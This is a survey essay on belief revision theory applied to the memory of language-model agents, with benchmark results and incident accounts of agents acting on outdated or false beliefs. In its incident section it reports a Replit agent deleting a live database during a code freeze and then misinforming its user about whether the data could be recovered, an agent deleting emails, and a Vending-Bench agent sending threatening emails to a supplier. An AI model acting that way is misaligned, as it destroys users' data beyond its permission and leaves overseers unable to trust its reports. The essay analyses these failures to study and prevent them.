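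In their example, exactly one of two objects, a book and a magazine, is on the floor. A robot then puts the book on the floor. The agent's original beliefs allowed for the book being there, so under Vacuity the agent simply adds the new fact to them. Since it still believes that only one object is on the floor, it concludes that the magazine isn't there. But the robot never touched the magazine, which may have been on the floor all along.

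Update gets this right by treating each possibility separately.

| Possible state before | Closest state with the book on the floor |
|---|---|
| Book on the floor, magazine elsewhere | Book on the floor, magazine elsewhere |
| Magazine on the floor, book elsewhere | Both on the floor |

The agent doesn't know which row it started in, so it keeps both results and leaves the magazine's position open. Revision looks for the states closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole. The first row already fits both the old beliefs and the new fact, so revision keeps that state and discards the other. If $[K]$ is the set of states the agent considers possible, and $\min_X [p]$ is the set of states closest to $X$ in which $p$ is true, the two operations are:

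$$[K * p] = \min_{[K]} [p] \qquad\qquad [K \diamond p] = \bigcup_{w \in [K]} \min_{w} [p]$$

Here $\diamond$ stands for update and $w$ for a single possible state.

An agent that confuses the two can get the new fact right and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Suppose that on Monday the release agent also backed up the database from the stored address, in case the release went wrong. On Thursday it learns that production is on machine B.

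| What happened | The agent assumes that production moved | The agent assumes that the old address was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Production moved on Wednesday | It keeps Monday's backup, correctly | It throws away a good backup |
| The old address was always wrong | It keeps a copy of some other machine and expects to restore production from it | It throws the copy away and makes a new one, correctly |

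The agent ends up with the same address in all four cases, so a test that checks only the current address would miss both mistakes.

The distinction matters for permissions too. If the owner withdrew an approval on Thursday, whatever the agent did under it on Tuesday was still permitted, but if there was never an approval, somebody may have to undo Tuesday's work. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between repealing a law from today and annulling it from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Governatori and Rotolo (2010) had to add an explicit representation of time to their AGM-style model of legislation to cover retroactive changes.

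Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed storing beliefs as pairs such as $\langle p, t_1 \rangle$, meaning that $p$ holds at time $t_1$. If exactly one of the book and the magazine is on the floor at $t_1$, then "the book is on the floor at $t_1$" implies that the magazine wasn't there at $t_1$, but "the book is on the floor at $t_2$" implies nothing about the magazine. The release agent's notes therefore need to record when the new address became correct, not only when the agent learned it.

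### Recording what a belief depends on

The agent needs a record of what depended on the old address to find the affected backup. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system keeps such records for a reasoning program. Doyle later preferred the name "reason maintenance" because the system tracks reasons and cannot check whether anything is true.

Doyle describes the system as a set of nodes, which stand for possible beliefs, and a set of reasons. Each reason has the form $(I, O, c)$. It supports the belief $c$ if the program believes every node in the in-list $I$ and none in the out-list $O$. The program holds a belief only if a non-circular chain of valid reasons leads to it. A premise has a reason with both lists empty.

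On Monday, the release agent's reasons might look like this:

| Reason | In-list | Out-list | Supported belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday's tests passed | Someone has merged code since Monday | The current code passes |
| 2 | The owner approved on Monday | Someone has merged code since Monday; the owner has withdrawn the approval | The release has approval |
| 3 | The company wiki gives address A | Production has moved since Monday | A is production |
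| 4 | The operations staff gave address A | Production has moved since Monday | A is production |
| 5 | The current code passes; the release has approval; A is production | (none) | The agent may publish to A |
| 6 | The agent may publish to A | (none) | Customers will have the new version on Friday |

On Tuesday a colleague merges the late fix, and the agent records the merge as a premise. Reasons 1 and 2 fail at once. The beliefs about the code and the approval lose their only support, so reason 5 fails, which makes reason 6 fail too. The agent no longer believes that customers will have the new version on Friday, even though nobody told it anything about customers. If it has already emailed them, the system can't recall the email.

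On Wednesday the agent learns that the wiki page is out of date and withdraws it as a source. Reason 3 fails, but the agent still believes the address because of reason 4. On Thursday it tests the merged code. The merge still blocks reason 1, so the agent adds a new reason with Thursday's result in the in-list and any merge since Thursday in the out-list. It again believes the code passes, but it can't publish until the owner approves the new code.

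The out-lists apply the default of persistence from the frame problem, so a belief stands until a listed cause retracts it. As with Reiter's axioms, if the designer forgot to list a cause, the belief will stand even when that cause occurs.

The system also can't interpret its nodes, so the surrounding program has to declare which ones contradict each other. Suppose the agent connects to A and sees a notice that it is a training machine. Once the program declares that this contradicts "A is production", a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking traces the contradiction back to assumptions, which are beliefs that depend on something being absent. It defeats one of them by supplying a reason for an item in its out-list. In this network, it would conclude that production has moved. If the operations staff had actually given the wrong address on Monday, the procedure couldn't reach that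 explanation, because it never removes premises and the only item in the out-list is a move. It would treat a correction as a change in the world, and the agent would keep its useless backup. A designer could prevent this by adding "the operations staff were mistaken" to the out-list.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 labels each belief with every minimal set of assumptions that would support it. "A is production" would have two such sets, one relying on the wiki and the other on the operations staff, and both would include the assumption that production hasn't moved. The agent can then work out what it could still do if the wiki were wrong, without first retracting anything. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

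### Whether a belief needs its reasons

Truth maintenance follows what philosophers call the foundations view, that an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. Under the coherence view, an agent may keep any belief that fits with its others, whatever that belief's origin. Researchers usually treat AGM as the formal version of the coherence view. Johnson and Shapiro (2000), in *Formalizing a Deductively Open Belief Space*, found little crossover between the two camps.

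Gilbert Harman defended coherence in 1986, partly on psychological grounds. Experiments had shown that people rarely remember why they believe something, and that they often keep a belief after its original evidence has been discredited. Harman also thought it rational to go on accepting a belief until there is a special reason to stop. In 1990, Gärdenfors added that keeping track of sources takes a lot of effort and is rarely useful, because justifications are seldom withdrawn.

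Doyle answers that a useful program needn't copy human memory. His answer seems especially apt for permissions, because an agent should stop relying on an approval once it learns that someone forged it. Harman's principle can also be written as a reason that supports a belief as long as the system doesn't hold "this belief has been challenged", so designers can make a foundations system as conservative as they like.

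Doyle objects that Gärdenfors never compared the computation needed to revise beliefs by tracking reasons with that needed to revise them by an entrenchment ranking. When every out-list is empty, updating the beliefs after a change in the reasons takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and typically much less. If any out-list is non-empty, the upper bound is exponential. Revising by a fixed entrenchment ranking also has an exponential upper bound, and a real agent would have to revise the ranking too.

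Gärdenfors also argued that a ranking of beliefs can already contain the reasons for them. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing a hat, and then gives up the belief about the rain. Whether the belief about the hat survives depends on how entrenched certain combinations of the two are, so the right ranking can encode that rain is Oscar's only reason to wear a hat. Doyle replied that when an agent draws an inference, recording it is easier than working out a new ranking of everything. Alvaro del Val later proved, in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994), that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. This undercuts the idea that one can express something the other can't, but it doesn't settle which is easier to build or keep accurate.

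A list of conclusions isn't enough to revise beliefs under either theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob no longer does and expects the opposite. A memory file that stored only their original conclusions would have been identical for both. Pollock and Gillies go further in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, concluding that an account of belief revision can't work from beliefs and logic alone and has to include the arguments behind the beliefs.

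For many facts, Gärdenfors seems right that an agent can keep a belief after forgetting the reasons for it, since forgetting a reason is different from learning that it was bad. If the agent's notes give a port number without a source, trying it takes little effort and a wrong number will probably fail at once. But a permission such as "publishing is allowed" fits with everything else in the file whether or not anyone gave it, so checking for coherence can't show whether the permission is real. And without a record of who gave the permission, and for what, the agent can't tell whether a later withdrawal applies to it. Gärdenfors's premise that justifications are seldom withdrawn also suits facts better than approvals, which people expect to be able to take back.

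The main difficulty with keeping every reason is getting the reasons right. A language model would have to identify what it relied on for each note, and a wrong entry would lead the agent to retract sound beliefs or keep stale ones. The computation is easier, since even a billion steps, the cubic bound for 1,000 beliefs, is little work for a computer. An agent that keeps no reasons has much more to recheck whenever it discovers a bad source. If 20 of its 1,000 notes came from the outdated wiki page, a record of sources would let it recheck just those 20. Without one, it has to recheck all 1,000 or accept that some are wrong.

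An intermediate policy is to record the reasons for beliefs but not always revise a belief when its reasons fail. In work on large plans, Doyle proposes revising a part of a plan only if the expected gain outweighs the effort of finding and revising that part. The agent then keeps some beliefs for a while after their reasons have failed, but it can still look up which ones.

### Applying the theory to agent memory

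Unlike the agents in logic textbooks, a language model agent has no single list of its beliefs. *Operative Contexts*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, distinguishes stored memory from operative context, which is the information that guides the agent's behaviour. Suppose the release agent deletes the old address from its memory file, but a summary in its context still contains it. The contraction has succeeded in the file, but the agent may still publish to the old machine. The paper uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated or wrongly scoped information guides an action and the user can't see this.

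*Operative Contexts* proposes letting users inspect and correct the context that the agent is acting on. It also outlines stress tests of whether an agent handles conflicting information, keeps each memory within its proper scope, picks out what the current task needs, and preserves uncertainty. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's own parameters. Deleting a line from a file changes only the explicit memory, so it may not meet AGM's condition for successful contraction, which is that the belief no longer follows from anything that remains.

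Several memory systems from 2026 borrow from the theory. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) presents Kumiho, a product of Park's own company. Kumiho stores versioned memories in a graph, and Park claims it is based on formal belief revision. Nous, the system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* (2026), stores how each observation changed the agent's picture of the world, which is close to storing a reason. It also limits how far information from each source can shift a belief, to defend against false memories planted by an attacker.

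*Belief Memory* (2026) addresses conclusions that an agent draws too early. After several timeouts, an ordinary memory might record that a service has failed and leave out the possibility that it was only limiting requests temporarily. The paper's system, BeliefMem, keeps both explanations and gives each a probability. This goes beyond AGM, in which the agent either believes a sentence or doesn't.

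The most important idealization is logical closure. Suppose the agent's notes state that the owner withdraws approval whenever a large customer asks for a delay, and on Thursday it reads that a large customer has asked for one. In AGM, the agent believes the approval has ended as soon as it adds Thursday's message to its beliefs. A language model has to make that inference, and it may not. Levi interpreted a closed set as what an agent is committed to believing rather than what it actually believes. On that reading, AGM can still show that the release agent made a mistake, but it doesn't explain how to avoid it. Closure also takes a lot of computation. Almeida and Casals note that revision is in general co-NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

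Closure also means that a single contradiction puts every sentence in the belief set, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. A closed set containing both "production is on A" and "production is not on A" would also contain "the owner approves every release". Real memory files often contain contradictions without this result. Many researchers therefore work with belief bases, which are finite lists of sentences that needn't contain their own consequences. A belief base can contain a contradiction until the agent resolves it. Contraction on a base also doesn't satisfy Recovery, so the approvals from the training exercise would not come back.

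The Success postulate is risky for an agent that reads web pages and email, because it requires the agent to believe whatever comes in. Logicians have developed alternatives, such as Makinson's screened revision, in which the agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. If a company protected the belief "only the owner can approve a release", the agent would reject a message saying that a colleague's approval is enough. It would still accept a forged message in the owner's name, because that message is consistent with the core.

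AGM's postulates also permit too much forgetting. They let an agent discard everything else it believed when it learns something contrary to its beliefs, so an agent that corrects one address could also discard its beliefs about the test results and the approval. Later researchers added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

Finally, the original theory covers one change to a set of beliefs, whereas an agent that runs for weeks makes hundreds. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed postulates for repeated revision in 1997, and logicians still disagree about the models that followed. Under one of these postulates, an agent that learns $p$ and then learns something that contradicts $p$ should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never learned $p$. Suppose the release agent hears on Tuesday that production is on B, and on Wednesday that it is on A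 and not on B. Forgetting Tuesday's message is right if the message was a mistake. But if production moved to B and then back to A, the agent should still believe that whatever ran on B on Tuesday ran in production.

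## Agents that acted on an outdated picture of their surroundings

In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that one of several recent outages of its shopping site involved an engineer who had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The case resembles the release agent's stored server address, except that the outdated information was in a wiki and a person acted on it. Several better-known failures of AI agents don't involve outdated beliefs.

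### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon disputed the Financial Times's coverage in a statement. Its retail staff had reviewed a few outages from a single week. Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and none affected Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. It blames the outage involving the AI tool on a user error by an engineering team, which its systems allowed to have a broader impact than it should have. It says it has since updated its internal guidance.

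*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a larger problem, drawing on reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC. Amazon's site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times saw two versions of a review-meeting document. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and the later one left this out. CNBC reported that the senior vice president in charge had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. The detail about the wiki comes from Amazon alone, and neither account identifies which outage it belongs to.

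The wiki page had presumably been right once, but it was already out of date when the tool read it, so the tool's belief was probably never true. Rereading the page would have produced the same bad advice, whereas a date on the page or a check of the running system might have exposed the error. The tool may also have drawn a poor inference from the page. Either way, a person acted on the advice and could have checked it first.

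### Shopkeepers waiting for deliveries

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on long but simple work by having language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered goods by email and sent a second agent to stock the machine. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it could keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages each.

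Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best-performing model, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

The failures usually started when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date given in the supplier's confirmation email. The goods often came later that day. When the second agent reported that there was nothing to stock, the first agent treated this as a serious fault. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed after about 18 simulated days, then found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI. The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same mistake about a delivery. The model later started writing its tool requests in the wrong format and failed to use a tool for about 1,300 messages.

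These agents' belief that the goods had arrived was false when they formed it and became true a few hours later. This is the reverse of a stale belief, but the remedy is the same, since checking the stock again in the afternoon would have been enough.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku acted on a belief that was no longer true. It checked the inventory once, before its order arrived, and correctly found nothing. It didn't check again after the goods came, and it emailed the supplier every day with growing threats. By message 1,460, it was complaining of 77 consecutive days of fees and demanding $30,926.50 within one second.

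This is probably the closest documented case to an agent carrying an early error for weeks, although the weeks were simulated and most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time. Haiku's visible history filled up after 32 simulated days on average, so the original stock check had probably left that history long before that email. Its daily complaints would have kept the conclusion visible, but not the observation it came from. The paper doesn't establish whether Haiku also recorded the error in its notes.

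An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar mistake. It had given up on the business, but hundreds of messages later it reread a delivery email and noticed from the date that the email had arrived after its failed attempt to restock. It inferred that the goods had since arrived, sent the second agent back, and made some sales.

A full context window doesn't explain these breakdowns well. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day the visible history filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history filled up, and GPT-4o mini agents did worse when they could see more of their history. Having notes didn't guarantee that an agent would use them, since Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never read them back.

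These models are now old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the test, which lasts a full simulated year and adds delayed and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund demands. Andon Labs, which created both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in that year, far more than the leading models do. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in a competitive variant, at $11,182. A bank balance doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from wrong beliefs about deliveries rather than poor prices or bad bargaining.

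### Lost files and deleted databases

In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who had asked it to move a folder's contents into a new subfolder. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. The database's summary, *Incident 1178*, says the moves then overwrote all but one of the files. Presumably each move gave a file the missing folder's name, replacing the file moved before it.

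The first-hand account is Gupta's post on the code-hosting site GitHub, which included a log of the session. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes the post as now deleted, so most of the public evidence is secondhand. The secondhand reports agree that the folder never existed, so the agent's belief in it was never true. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which analyses why agents fail at long tasks, calls this a false transition, in which the agent takes a failed command for a successful one. Expiry is a missed transition, in which the surroundings change and the agent doesn't notice. Gemini CLI could have avoided its false transition by listing the folder's contents before it moved anything.

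Many other widely reported deletions aren't cases of expiry either. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was still in force, so the agent had either lost the instruction or ignored it. The agent then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

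The forum post *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* describes how a user of the coding tool Cursor lost 883 files to a renaming script. The agent had written the script for one command shell but run it in another, so its belief that the script would work was wrong from the start. In February 2026, another agent deleted a researcher's emails after a compaction had dropped an instruction that was still in force.

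Some of these deletions had causes other than stale beliefs and need a different safeguard, since a fresh lookup wouldn't have fixed the renaming script.

### What incident reports can establish about frequency

A good incident report can show that a kind of failure happens, and a session log can show how it happened. Neither can show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar agent runs ended well or went wrong unnoticed.

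Public reports are also a biased sample, because someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an agent and publish it. People notice a deleted database at once, but if an agent books an appointment at a clinic's old address, the patient may blame the clinic, and nobody checks the agent's log. The public learned of Amazon's wiki only because the company was responding to press coverage of its outages.

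Counting database entries has further problems. The AI Incident Database lists a single press report for the Gemini CLI case. The OECD runs another collection, which gathers news stories automatically. Its AI-written entry, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), combines Gupta's lost files with a separate security flaw that let attackers steal data. Anyone adding up both collections would count the file loss twice and might miss that the security flaw was a different event. Neither entry classifies the case by whether a belief had expired, so a researcher would have to work that out from the logs, if they survive.

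### Whether agents notice that time has passed

Experiments can measure how often agents act on outdated information, at least on their own tasks, because the researchers control when the surroundings change. Language models have no sense of duration, which is one basic obstacle to noticing such changes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model processes tokens, and that its input does not show how long a tool or a network connection took. If a user returns after a week, the new message follows the old one just as it would after a minute, unless the software adds a timestamp.

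Adding timestamps helps less than one might expect. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 76 scenarios, on topics from stock prices to published regulations, and generated 1,864 conversations from them. In each conversation, an agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result could answer. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's question. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept only the 3,016 samples on which people clearly agreed.

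The score averages the model's success on the two kinds of sample:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{lookups when people wanted one}}{\text{samples where people wanted one}} + \frac{\text{direct answers when people wanted one}}{\text{samples where people wanted one}}\right)$$

A model scores 50% if it always looks again or if it never does. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models looked things up more often when they had timestamps, but they did so for stable facts as well as changeable ones. They also looked more often in conversations with more turns, which suggests that they were using the number of messages to roughly estimate how much time had passed.

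The models' written reasoning helps explain this. In six Qwen3 models, fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces contained a timestamp. A reminder that the environment might change made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped a few advanced models, including o3, and extra training on such cases greatly improved the small models Cheng and colleagues tried it on. But the study measures agreement with people's judgment, not whether the information had changed, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

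*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models in a simulated workplace that really changes a value, but only after the agent has seen it, so any belief the agent formed from that value is out of date. The source page stays available throughout. In one task, the agent books a clinic session whose location then moves. In another, it approves an insurance claim after the policy's limit has changed. The right amount is the claim minus the deductible, up to the current limit. For example, if the claim is $900, the deductible is $100 and the limit has fallen from $1,000 to $600, an agent using the old limit would approve $800 instead of $600.

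| Task | Model | Extra information before the final step | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | None | 0 of 16 |
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | A reminder to check, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | The current location | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Opus 5 | None | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 1 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | The current policy | 9 of 10 |

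When Opus 5 saw the new location, it almost always booked correctly, so it wasn't ignoring information it had. On the insurance task it returned to the policy page unprompted, which shows that the same model may check in one program and not in another. The samples are small, and the improvement for Sonnet 5 isn't statistically significant after correcting for all the tests in the paper. Still, a reminder with a link barely improved the bookings, which suggests that adding a line to the instructions may not solve the problem.

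Beliefs can also become outdated within seconds. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests agents that operate a graphical screen, including on a task where a trading signal reverses after two seconds. The agent succeeded every time when the screen stayed unchanged until it acted, and also when the screen kept changing but the test accepted the action that had been right at the start. When the action had to be right for the current screen, the agent always failed, even though it met the response deadline. In a second task, the agent had to click on a moving balloon. At higher speeds, its clicks always missed when based on its first view and always hit when based on the latest view, with the same response time. A faster model would have less of this problem, but in this task a newer observation was enough to fix it.

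Sometimes an agent keeps observing its environment and still doesn't register that it has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) asks agents to work out what determines outcomes in an environment, then changes it. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, the agents gave identical descriptions before and after the change. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%. The agents' descriptions were mostly correct but incomplete, so an agent could miss a change in a factor it had never identified.

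### Making the agent keep a current description

Amazon researchers have found that agents which reason for a long time without checking their environment form assumptions that drift away from it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*. One response is to make the agent write down what it currently believes and check that description as it works. Progression of States, the system that Luo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, does this after every step. The agent chooses its actions from a structured belief instead of from its whole history:

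$$B_t = (W_t,\; G,\; \Delta_t^E,\; \Delta_t^A)$$

$W_t$ describes the things in the world that matter to the task, their states and the relations between them. Each state and relation has a source and a confidence score. $G$ is the goal, $\Delta_t^E$ lists what the agent still needs to learn, and $\Delta_t^A$ lists what it still needs to do. The agent picks one of these gaps to work on, acts, and drafts a new description from the result. Another call to the same model, called the Belief Sentinel, checks the draft for contradictions, both internal and with the evidence so far. The agent corrects the draft before adopting it.

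The system also checks whether the agent is stuck, using the last eight steps:

$$H_t = 1 - \max_{X \in \{E,A\}} \big[P_X \max(S_t, R_t)\big]$$

$P_X$ is the share of gaps of one type that have stayed open throughout, $S_t$ is the share of steps without progress, and $R_t$ measures how often the agent returns to an earlier description. If every gap has stayed open, six of the eight steps made no progress, and the agent never returned to an earlier description, then $H_t = 1 - 1 \times 0.75 = 0.25$, which is low enough to trigger a recovery. The agent then receives an instruction to stop the unproductive pattern and either find new evidence or make a relevant change. In one example, an agent diagnosing a slow inventory service kept searching logs that couldn't distinguish between two explanations. After the recovery instruction, it took three more unhelpful actions, then checked processor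 activity and went on to submit the correct diagnosis.

The table gives success rates in percent for the best rival method, followed by Progression of States.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 72.4 → 88.8 | 91.8 → 94.0 | 95.5 → 97.0 |
| LOCA-Bench (office and data tasks) | 52.6 → 56.4 | 70.9 → 74.3 | 65.9 → 70.9 |
| RCA-100 (causes of software faults) | 28.2 → 38.8 | 41.8 → 51.5 | 40.8 → 49.5 |
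| ClinDiag (medical diagnosis) | 41.9 → 45.0 | 51.8 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 |

The system came first in all twelve comparisons, though with GLM-5.3 it led by only two of ALFWorld's 134 tasks. Without the consistency check on the description, its ALFWorld score with Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 88.8% to 73.9%. On RCA-100 with the same model, it used 5.06 times as many tokens as an agent that read its full history. Luo and colleagues warn that repeatedly rewriting the description in words can drop or distort information, and that a consistent description may still be wrong if the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

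This approach suits some of the earlier failures better than others. A consistency check might have caught Gemini CLI's missing folder if the evidence included the error message. Haiku's daily complaints are the kind of repetition the recovery step is designed to detect, and requiring new evidence might have led it to check the inventory again.

The release agent would gain much less. If production moves on Wednesday and the agent sees no sign of it, the old address is still consistent with everything the agent has observed, so the Belief Sentinel has no conflict to flag. The confidence score doesn't fall as the belief gets older either. An agent that publishes to the wrong machine isn't stuck, so no recovery starts. None of the four benchmarks focuses on changes that other people make while the agent is working, so it's unclear from the results how much the system would help with those.

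## Stored facts that are no longer true

Suppose the release agent does learn about Wednesday's server move and saves a note about it. Its memory then contains two notes, "production is on machine A" from Monday and "production is on machine B" from Wednesday. The agent may still publish to machine A on Friday if it retrieves only the old note, or retrieves both and uses the wrong one.

### How an old entry can outrank its replacement

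Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, break a memory system into four parts:

1. Writing. After a session, the software saves the text itself, or a language model turns it into short facts or a summary.
2. Storage. The entries go into a file or database. In many systems, an embedding model also gives each entry a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.
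3. Retrieval. When a question arrives, the system computes the question's vector, ranks the entries by how close they are to it, and puts the top few into the context.
4. Use. The language model reads those entries and answers or acts.

The usual measure of closeness between a question $q$ and an entry $m$ is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

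This formula doesn't include time. The question "which machine is production on?" matches both of the agent's notes about equally well, since both mention production and the question can't name the right machine. Small differences in wording therefore decide which note ranks first. If Wednesday's note reads "ops have moved prod to B", Monday's tidier but outdated note may well rank above it.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often searches rank an outdated fact first, using public facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. On 468 test questions, similarity ranking put an outdated value first 53.0% of the time and the current one first 46.4% of the time. A standard keyword search did worse, putting an outdated value first 59.2% of the time.

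An outdated entry in the context can do a lot of damage. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), agents passed 75.8% of tests when the retrieved entries included nothing stale and harmful, and 6.0% when they did. If $\pi$ is the share of cases with such an entry, the expected pass rate is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.758\,(1 - \pi) + 0.060\,\pi$$

For Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations, $\pi$ was 27%, which gives a predicted pass rate of 57%. Lowering $\pi$ to 8%, as the paper's own system did, raises the prediction to 70%. This 13-point gain is close to the 12 points reported in the paper.

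### Changes that nobody announces

The two notes about production mention the same thing, but new information often doesn't mention the old belief it makes untenable. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. In its example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the same user says they broke their leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that remembers both messages shouldn't suggest cycling to work this week.

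Chao and colleagues built 400 such scenarios, of two types. In a same-attribute conflict, both messages concern the same fact about the user. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg undermines the cycling commute. Language models generated the messages and people reviewed them. Each pair of messages sits in a history of unrelated conversations of up to 150,000 tokens.

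Every scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in all.

| Kind of question | In the cycling example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still commute by cycling? | Recognises that the injury has changed this |
| False premise | The user rides every day, so can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Points out that the user can't be riding now |
| Unprompted | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggests something other than cycling |

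A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last three columns use the same base model, first alone and then with each of two memory systems described in the following sections.

| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with LightMem | GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM |
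|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Same attribute, false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same attribute, unprompted | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Propagated, direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Propagated, false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
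| Propagated, unprompted | 55.0 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without added memory, recognised 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time when the question assumed the old fact. This matters because people's requests often contain assumptions, and the person making the request may not have noticed the change.

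Some of the propagated conflicts are debatable. In one, a user has settled in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a dry heatwave. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. A model that keeps the old belief may just be cautious, so the propagated scores probably understate what the models can do.

The score for Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't in the original paper, comes from the project's code repository, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reused the propagated conflicts in a different format, in which an agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared plans, and the agent returns. With a plain memory, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the propagated conflicts in the original format,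 but scores from the two formats are only loosely comparable. Stronger models have come out since both sets of tests.

### Retrieving the right fact and not using it

LightMem was the best of the existing memory systems in the STALE tests, so Chao and colleagues looked at where it went wrong. For direct and false-premise questions, the 20 entries it retrieved included the new evidence 77.5% of the time.

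| When the question was | New evidence retrieved | Old entry ranked first | Wrong answer although the new evidence was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| False premise | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Unprompted | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

Retrieval worked about equally well for direct and false-premise questions, so it can't explain why the model failed so much more often on false-premise ones. The ranking of the old entry doesn't fully explain the failures either. On unprompted questions, the old entry ranked first only a quarter of the time, yet the model still failed in most cases where it had the new evidence.

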